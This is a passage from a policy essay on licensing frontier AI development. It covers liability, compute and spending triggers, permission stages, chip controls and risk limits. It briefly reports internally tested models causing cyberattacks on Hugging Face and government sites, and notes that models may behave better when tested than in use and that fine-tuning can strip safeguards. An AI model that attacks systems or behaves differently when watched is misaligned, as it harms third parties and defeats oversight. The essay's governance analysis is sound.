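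Governments may know things that developers don't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make weapons. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator understands, and found that a compulsory standard can correct for companies that underestimate it. Lawsuits and regulation can do little about the part of the risk that nobody understands.

The last condition is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost nothing until somebody suffers harm, but then they are expensive. Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. A regulator costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. The cost of regulating frontier AI should be modest, because Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). An agency that costs $500 million a year would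 pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 20,000.

On three of the four conditions, the test favours regulation for tail risks. It favours liability for many other harms, such as a faulty AI product losing a customer's data, because the developer could pay for the damage and the victim would know whom to sue.

### The case for a licence in particular

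The argument for a licence, instead of standards backed by fines, is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models need special treatment: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. Together these problems make a late check nearly useless, because a fine cannot recover a model that a thief has copied or its developer has published for download.

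A licence requirement also changes what developers learn about their products. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, studied what they call approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can veto the next step based on the results. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have gathered otherwise, so the company tests more. A company with other products on the way also has much more reason to be candid than it would under a disclosure rule without a veto, because it will soon need the same officials' approval again.

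Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. Events have since strengthened the case for acting before release. Over the summer, AI companies' experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on the software company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. In response, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) call for legal safety measures covering development in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. The incidents were far from catastrophic. They are good evidence that developers can fail to contain a model, but only weak evidence about how often such a failure would kill anyone.

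### Objections and replies

Officials who know less than the companies they oversee tend to defer to them, and Ball expects this to happen with a central AI regulator. Ball also worries that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI, would lobby an agency that can block models for restrictions unrelated to catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, so a regulator could also come to find concentration convenient.

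A narrow mandate partly addresses this. If the law lets the agency consider only catastrophic risk, the agency cannot use licensing to protect lawyers' fees. A high threshold can also exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Deference to the biggest developers is harder to prevent, because that requires expert reviewers whose careers do not depend on the industry, and there are few of them.

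The most serious objection to licensing is probably that it causes delay. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the testing beforehand, not from the decision. Ball argues that every month matters in competition with China. Delay could even increase tail risk if, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect, defenders need frontier models to protect critical infrastructure from malicious ones.

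Suppose, again with invented figures, that holding back a model for three months costs $50 billion in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 1 in 200, a hundred times the reduction needed to cover the agency's budget. On those figures, anyone who thinks a given model has less than a 1 in 200 chance of causing such a disaster should oppose the delay. Supporters can reply that the worst outcomes would kill far more than a million people, that much of the review can overlap with testing the developer would do anyway, and that most benefits would be delayed rather than lost. Some would still be lost, because a patient who dies waiting for a new drug cannot benefit from it later. On foreign competition, Carpenter and Ezell recall that Europe once had laxer drug rules than the United States and moved towards the American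 standard. However, approving a drug first does not give a country a military advantage.

A government could also use licences to punish companies it dislikes. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers this risk especially high for AI because models produce speech. In the article's main example, however, there was no licensing law, and the Trump administration used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to shut down two models. Londoño calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but considers the improvised system worse, because a formal process at least requires technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. Governments can evidently stop a model without a licensing law. Requiring the regulator to state a risk limit in advance would narrow its discretion further, provided that officials cannot manipulate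 the risk estimate.

That proviso leads to the objection that seems hardest to answer, which is that there is no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong. They can define liver damage, count cases among thousands of patients and calculate a probability. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for AI catastrophes and named this as perhaps the most important obstacle to requiring approval. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mostly covers dangers that somebody has already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis had a similar weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better when tested than in use.

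Carpenter and Ezell answer their own objection with the history of American drug regulation, which began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market. The power to veto new drugs came decades later, after the science of testing had improved. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning may fail for the worst risks, because a society might not recover from the disaster that taught it what to change. They also cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

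Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator should in principle refuse a licence if there is no test for the risk. But the licensing requirement amounts to a ban if no evidence could ever satisfy the regulator, and becomes a formality if the regulator settles for whatever evidence exists.

The remaining objection concerns what a model is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect how fast it changes society to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations adapt than by progress in capabilities. They want a broad range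 of defences centred on resilience, which is now the most neglected. On this view, the safety of a general-purpose model depends heavily on the world around it, so a check on the model alone covers too little. Developers also change their models almost weekly, and customers modify them, so it is unclear what the licence would cover.

A licensing regulator does not have to judge every use, however. Nuclear regulators license a reactor without asking what people will do with the electricity, and an AI regulator could likewise examine only the few routes to catastrophe. Slow adoption by businesses also gives little protection against a single attacker, who can use the technology before they do. Resilience is a more serious alternative to licensing, because faster vaccines and better-defended computer systems reduce the harm from any dangerous model, including unlicensed ones. In Shavell's terms,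 they lower *h*. If *h* fell far enough that developers could pay for the harm they caused, much of the case for licensing would disappear.

### What the alternatives do about tail risk

| Instrument | What it does about a possible catastrophe | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Shows outsiders the warning signs that the developer has found | The developer can report a high risk and carry on |
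| Registration | Tells the government who is building what | Nobody has to assess the risk |
| Liability | Rewards care, up to the amount the developer could pay | Gives no extra reason to prevent the largest disasters |
| Regulation of the company | Covers security, staff and internal use as well as models | Misses dangerous developers below the size threshold |
| Licensed private governance | Has outside experts set standards and check them | Developers can decline to join |
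| Licence with a risk limit | Stops the activity until the developer shows that the risk is low enough | Depends on the estimate, and delays safe models too |

Regulating the company determines whom the law covers, so it can be combined with a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from disclosure to something like nuclear licensing, without choosing between them. Regulating the company suits tail risk because several routes to disaster do not depend on the properties of any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act independently and the other can supply information about pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the largest firms. A licence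 for only those firms would have the same problem.

Ball's own proposal is licensed private governance. A government commission would license several independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers' risk management. Each would publish safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers could not be sued under ordinary accident law when customers misused their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a verification organisation was negligent in its work, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. Ball hopes this threat would keep developers away from lenient organisations, and that competition would produce better oversight methods than a single agency could.

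This bargain is attractive for ordinary misuse, but its reward is weakest for the most extreme harms. A developer with $500 billion gains nothing from protection against the part of a $10 trillion claim that it could never pay. It would join for protection against smaller claims, and the effect on catastrophic risk would depend on whether the organisations chose to set strict standards for it. Ball offers the option of limiting protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. That would restore the threat of lawsuits for damage between $500 million and the developer's total assets. Above that, a developer would have no more financial reason for care than it has today. The commission might also hesitate to use its main penalty if most of the industry had joined the same organisation.

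### When a licence is the better choice

The comparison favours a licence over the other instruments when five conditions hold:

1. The harm could far exceed what the developer could pay. If a catastrophe is possible at all, this is hard to dispute. How likely one is remains contested.
2. The first serious accident could be irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on slow social change suggests more time to react, while a model that spreads after theft or publication leaves very little.
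3. Few developers can build a dangerous model, and the regulator can find them. This is a reasonable description of the frontier, but falling costs could end it, and evasion or foreign development could weaken it sooner.
4. The reduction in risk is worth the delay. People disagree about this mainly because they disagree about the size of the risk.
5. The regulator can tell an acceptably safe application from a dangerous one, and the law keeps politicians and developers from deciding the answer for it. Carpenter and Ezell doubted the first half in 2024, and Londoño and Ball doubt the second.

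If only the fifth fails, disclosure and company-wide security rules are safer first steps than a licence, because they produce evidence without certifying anything as safe. But they would leave a developer free to go ahead with a model that later proves catastrophic.

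## Choosing which developers, models and stages need a licence

A licensing law has to define who must apply, and everyone outside the definition carries on as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence cuts the risk from the activities it covers by 90%, but that 20% of the original risk comes from activities it does not cover. The covered 80% shrinks to 8%, the other 20% stays, and 28% of the risk remains. In general, a licence that covers a share *c* of the risk and cuts that share by a fraction *e* leaves:

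1 − *c* × *e*

A perfect licence with the same coverage would still leave 20% of the risk, while extending the imperfect licence to half of the uncovered activities would leave 19%. Coverage therefore deserves as much attention as strictness. Coverage depends on the trigger, the measurable fact that brings a developer or model under the law, and on the stage at which the developer needs permission.

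### Training computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the same figure. None of these rules requires a licence, but a licensing law could use the same thresholds.

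Neither number is based on a scientific finding. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a certain level of computation, but that level varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Two of the four would also require a licence starting at 10²⁵.

By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ operations and 22 more that might have. Developers often keep the figure secret, so Epoch estimated some of the figures from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would need the developers' own records. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will be unremarkable. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, took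 about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so if the threshold stayed fixed, developers would still need licences for models no more capable than GPT-4.

Dangerous models can fall below a computation threshold because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations this year will take 10²⁴ in two years. Across the whole interval, a threshold that officials last reviewed two years ago could be out of date by a factor of anywhere from 4 to 2,500. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate. It tracks the model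 that reaches each level of ability with the least computation, a method that Epoch AI distrusts because each trend line rests on a handful of models.

Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the computation. A licensed model could therefore help produce a nearly equal one that needs no licence. Legislators could also count the teacher's computation, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list a series of similar questions that a statute would have to settle, such as whether failed training runs count and what happens if models go on learning while customers use them.

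Developers have also shifted computation to later steps. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training, the refinement after initial training, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this. A finished model can improve further if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts at each question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that spends more computation on each answer. The European threshold and the revoked American one both exclude the computation spent on answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, matched the much larger o1 in mathematics and programming, although Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10²⁵ training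 operations.

A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover some models that do not need a licence and miss some that do. It is still a useful first filter if someone has the power to change it and another trigger covers the models it misses.

### Spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, a $1 billion trigger based on a developer's spending in the previous calendar year and its planned spending for the current one. The trigger would apply whatever mix of training, reasoning time and cooperating models a company's product relied on. A company might try to avoid it by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating firms under common control as one. The attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

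They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do. That may be true, but the companies' spending can change fast. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion in less than two weeks. These figures probably include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but a dollar threshold needs regular revision too.

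A spending trigger's more serious weakness is that it misses developers who follow the leaders cheaply. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found it better at cyberattack tasks than any other model then available for download. A trigger set high enough to cover only the biggest spenders could leave out the maker of a model that any attacker can obtain.

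California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is easier to audit than research spending. But revenue is a better guide to how much paperwork a company can afford than to whether its model is dangerous. A company can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything, and one that gives its models away may never earn much from them.

### Measured capability

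A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. A licensing trigger based on what models can do would therefore be the most direct, and should stay useful the longest. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explained that governments rely on training computation because they often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when thieves may already have it.

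Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

A regulator could remove most of this incentive by using the triggers in sequence. Every developer whose computation or spending exceeded a low threshold would have to notify the regulator and run specified tests, and the regulator would use the results to decide which developers needed a full licence. Developers could not then avoid the licence by declining to test. They might still test half-heartedly, so the regulator would need access to the model to repeat the tests.

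### Large computing clusters

The remaining trigger applies to whoever operates the machines. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licence for cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second. Licensees would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The threshold equals the speed of roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. A site at the threshold, running at full speed, would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could not practically train a covered model at one unlicensed site. The trigger also covers computation used after training, because it applies whether the chips are training a model or running it.

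A threshold this low would cover many operators who will never train a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw as much power as 100 H100s, while 335 to 1,325 draw as much as 10,000 H100s. Most of these data centres do other work, but the regulator would have to find out which ones. The number of owners above a fixed threshold will also grow, since chips keep getting faster. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded that a determined developer could evade limits on cluster size, though at far higher cost for a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations than for one trained with more than 10²⁵.

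Cluster records are probably most useful for checking the other triggers. If a developer declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations, its cloud provider can compare that figure with the computing time it billed.

### The stage at which permission is needed

An early decision can prevent more harm, but the regulator has less evidence on which to base it:

| Permission needed for | What a refusal could prevent | Evidence available by then |
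|---|---|---|
| Operating a cluster | Training at an insecure site or for an unknown customer | The operator's identity, hardware and security plans |
| Training | The existence of a dangerous model, and so its theft | Forecasts, and tests of earlier or smaller models |
| Internal use | Loss of control inside the company | First tests of the model itself |
| Release as a service | Misuse by customers | Fuller tests, and experience from internal use |
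| Publication of the weights | Misuse that nobody can then stop | All of the above, and records of how customers used the service |

(The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)

In 2024, Smith proposed requirements at three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Security rules would apply throughout. Developers would test the model at intervals during training and again before deployment, and watch for dangerous use afterwards. Smith also considered requiring a licence only for deployment and refusing it to any developer that had trained the model carelessly.

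Licensing only deployment has the advantage of requiring a single decision, and it would give a developer who wanted to sell the model a good reason to take care. But refusing a licence would come too late to undo a theft. In Smith's example, a company trains a frontier model on a badly secured cluster and a rival country steals it. The rival country certainly won't apply for a deployment licence, and the company may never apply either.

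Testing can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the attack on Hugging Face came from models it was testing internally (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*). If only release required a licence, OpenAI would not have needed permission for that test. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to build in a means of immediate shutdown and would let federal officials order its use. The bill would help stop an attack in progress, but it would not require developers to show in advance that their tests are safe.

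A licence for internal use is harder to define than one for training or release, because internal use has no single start date. Developers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and staff may work with one long before customers see it. The EU's AI Act has a research exemption but, on a reading that Ansari cites, covers most internal use. How the Act's duties should apply while a model is running has yet to be worked out. A regulator could instead require permission for specific steps that raise the danger, such as connecting the model to the internet or letting it change the company's own software.

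ControlAI divides the work differently. Its three tiers are:

- a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, for which the developer must submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous
- the compute licence for cloud companies and data centres
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, who must declare its purpose and the sector it is for

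Smith's third stage covers the developer that deploys a model, while ControlAI's third tier also covers the businesses that build on it. One aim is to stop a developer from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved for a single harmless use. Thousands of businesses might have to apply, so ControlAI would automatically approve products that closely resemble licensed ones and add no significant capability. ControlAI's scheme has no separate tier for internal use or for publishing weights, so its training licence would have to deal with both, when the regulator knows least about the model.

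Publishing a model's weights deserves a separate licensing decision because the regulator cannot reverse it. If a developer offers a model only as a service, the regulator can withdraw the licence and have the service switched off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the model even if the licence is withdrawn. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and Ansari warns that it can remove built-in safeguards.

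A licence can also set conditions on how a model is used while it is offered as a service, which would cover some of the computation that training thresholds don't count. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and found that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. But Ansari concluded that these methods are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable attackers. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

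Refusing to let a developer publish a model's weights also keeps them from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. As a compromise, the regulator could license a new model first as a service and consider publication some months later, when it has seen what customers try to do with the model and defenders have had time to prepare.

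### Developers outside the regime

By Epoch AI's general measure of ability, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. People have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. An American licence would therefore not cover a large supply of slightly older models.

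How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. For cyberattacks, AISI put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a gap of a few months, because models currently improve a lot in that time.

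If nothing else changed, an ability that an American regulator kept off the market might be available for download within a year. The licence would still delay its spread, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair software or stockpile vaccines. The delay might be longer than the present gap suggests, because developers who distil American models cannot copy one they have no access to. They also have less hardware. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

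Open-weight models from domestic developers are easier to cover because the regulator has jurisdiction over those developers. Even so, The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not include open models so far.

Licensing could also push developers abroad. The licence at the start of this section covers 80% of the original risk and removes 90% of what it covers, leaving 28%. If developers responsible for 10 percentage points of the original risk move outside its reach, coverage falls to 70% and 37% of the risk remains (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). A stricter licence can leave more risk than a looser one if it drives developers away. If the regulator tightened the licence to remove 99% of the covered risk, and this made those developers leave, about 31% would remain, compared with 28% under the looser licence. The calculation assumes that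 the developers are equally dangerous abroad, but they may become more dangerous if supervision there is poor.

A company can move its registered office in a few weeks, but its chips, power supply and staff are much harder to move. A law can also make moving less useful by covering training inside the country, companies with headquarters there, and models offered to its residents, wherever those models were trained. Drug regulators already use the last kind of rule, called a market-access condition. A foreign drug company needs approval to sell to Americans, and a regulator could similarly require a foreign AI developer to prove that it had trained its model securely. Such a condition works only to the extent that developers want access to the market. It does not bind a developer that sells nothing in the country, and it is hard to enforce when residents can download the model for free.

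### Certifying countries and controlling chips

An AI regulator would soon run out of staff if it had to inspect every foreign developer. It could instead certify another country's whole licensing regime and accept the models licensed there. The American aviation authority does something similar. It assesses whether a country's own regulator meets international standards, and airlines from countries that fail cannot start new services to the United States. Certification would give a small country a reason to set up a proper regime, because its developers would lose foreign customers without one. However, countries might certify their allies for diplomatic reasons.

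Belfield's proposal of 2024 combined certification with control over chips, and took its institutions from nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. Belfield's version for AI would develop in steps:

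1. National governments require notice of frontier training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their own approval before a run begins. They later also decide on release.
2. An International AI Agency develops common safeguards, monitors whether countries apply them, and certifies those that do. Like the IAEA, it also helps members share the benefits of the technology.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regime cannot import advanced AI chips. A registry gives each chip an identity, and inspectors audit a random sample.

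Countries would join because of the chips. Belfield pointed out that many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear export list has six to 59 manufacturers. By that measure, AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

Other parts of the comparison are less encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. China, the country whose participation would matter most, makes some AI chips of its own. A finished model, unlike the material nuclear inspectors count, can be copied and downloaded across borders. Belfield assumed that frontier models would keep needing more and more computation, and accepted that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or dispersed training removed that need.

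Inspectors would also have to find existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the threshold falls. Researchers can use public records to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually recognise a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment if nobody is trying to hide it, but smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Even the smallest site in that range, running at 40% of its maximum speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

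## Setting the level of catastrophic risk a licence may allow

Once the law has settled who must apply for a licence, the regulator needs to set a limit on the risk it will accept. It should publish this limit before judging any applications. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. They reviewed the limits used in several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from another industry or country.

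Copying would go badly wrong for AI. Many regulators cap the risk to any one person at a one in a million chance of death per year. If 10,000 people live near a chemical plant and each faces exactly that risk, the plant kills one of them every 100 years on average. Now apply the same cap to an AI model that might kill everyone on Earth. Each person's risk equals the chance of the catastrophe, so the cap allows a one in a million yearly chance of 8 billion deaths:

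8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

Each person is as safe as the plant's neighbours, but the expected toll is 800,000 times as high. A limit designed for a single plant works because few people live near the plant.

### The forms a limit can take

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Individual risk | Nobody's yearly chance of death from the activity may exceed a fixed number |
| Frequency against number of deaths | *F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*ᵃ for every number of deaths *N* |
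| As low as reasonably practicable | Add each safeguard unless its cost exceeds *D* × (value of the harm it prevents) |
| Benefits outweigh risks | *B* > *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … |
| Marginal risk | (risk with the model) − (risk without it) ≤ a fixed number |

In the second rule, *F*(*N*) is the yearly chance of *N* or more deaths, so the rule limits exceedance probabilities directly. The constant *C* sets the overall strictness, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the permitted chance falls as the toll rises. When the toll rises tenfold, the permitted chance falls by a factor of 10 if *a* is 1 and by a factor of 100 if *a* is 2. The higher exponent reflects a special aversion to large disasters.

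For the largest disasters, the rule sets limits too low for any evidence about a new technology to support. If a regulator starts from Britain's nuclear level of 1 in 100,000 per year for 100 deaths and extends the line to 8 billion deaths, the limit for human extinction is 1 in 8 trillion per year with *a* = 1 and 1 in 640 billion billion with *a* = 2. The regulator therefore has to flatten the line at some number of deaths, beyond which the limit stays the same however many more people would die.

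Existing limits on acceptable risk differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in 1 million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations.

Under the third rule, known as ALARP, a developer must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. *D* is the ratio of cost to benefit at which the disproportion counts as gross. At $10 million per life, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $80 million a year, and one that lowers it by one in a million is worth $80 billion. A developer could have to spend nearly everything it has because of a change in probability that nobody can measure. Koessler and colleagues report that critics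 call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution.

The fourth rule compares the total benefit, *B*, with the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A large enough benefit can therefore justify any risk. Counting only lives, a model that saves 100,000 people a year by speeding up medical research could carry a 1 in 80,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people and still break even. Shipping regulators have used a version of this rule. They measured benefit by company revenue, worked out how much of it justifies one expected death in aviation, and applied the ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect a fundamental scientific advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical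 and uncertainty is high.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world without that model. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

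The weakness of marginal risk as a standard is that it depends on the choice of baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can climb without anyone noticing. Suppose each new model may add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, and the regulator then makes the new level the baseline. After 50 models, the yearly risk has risen by 1 in 2,000, and no developer has broken the rule. Developers might also excuse their own recklessness by predicting that their competitors will be reckless.

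### Sharing one budget among developers

A fixed total for the whole industry prevents this creep. Suppose, for illustration, that a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and that five developers each have four licensed models. With equal shares, each model gets:

1/10,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = 1/200,000, or 5 in a million per year

The division is valid even if the catastrophes are not independent, because the chance that at least one happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. But it leaves out a disaster that two models could cause only together, because that risk is in neither developer's share.

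If a sixth developer arrives with four models, either each model's share of the risk budget falls to about 4.2 in a million or the total rises to 1.2 in 10,000. Lowering the shares would mean reopening licences that the regulator has granted, so the regulator would be wise to reserve part of the budget for newcomers. Models with published weights are a harder problem, since people can go on using them for years. If every developer published four new models a year and the old ones stayed in use, there would be 60 models after three years instead of 20. The regulator would also have to subtract the risk from foreign and unlicensed models. If that risk already reached 1 in 10,000, a strict reading of the limit would leave nothing for licensed models.

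A limit on one kind of risk has to be lower than a limit on the total. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum, to simplify licensing. An AI regulator that divided a model's limit of 5 in a million equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow about 1.7 in a million for each. A combined limit lets a developer offset a higher risk of one kind with a lower risk of another.

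The risk budget means little until the regulator defines what counts as a catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of the hypothetical virus laboratory killing a million people amounts to 100. The regulator must also choose the period over which to measure the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might fit a company's planning, but an attacker may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a 12-month limit would leave that attack out.

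### Why companies use capability thresholds instead

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of stating risk limits. These thresholds are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. A company specifies in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then tests its models for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

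Estimating a model's risk is harder than testing its abilities, because the developer also needs to know how many people want to carry out an attack, how competent they are and how well society could withstand it, and there are few past incidents to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 experts and found that there was still no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The classical methods assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but engineers cannot do this for a general-purpose model in open-ended use.

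Koessler and colleagues want companies to set risk limits and use them to set capability thresholds. Suppose the limit for a certain kind of biological attack is 1 in 100,000 per year, and that ten groups attempt one each year. If every group can use the model, it may add at most one in a million to each group's chance of success. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which it would add more. If the number of groups rises to 100, the model may add at most one in ten million, so the capability threshold has to fall even though the model has not changed.

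A company that picks the threshold directly skips this reasoning and loses several things:

- It considers whether a model could cause a disaster but not how likely the disaster is. The threshold may then be too strict as well as too lax, since attackers may have no access to the model.
- It cannot tell whether its thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks allow the same amount of risk, so it may spend its safety budget in the wrong place.
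- It finds the safeguards harder to justify, because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, they no longer connect to a particular accident.

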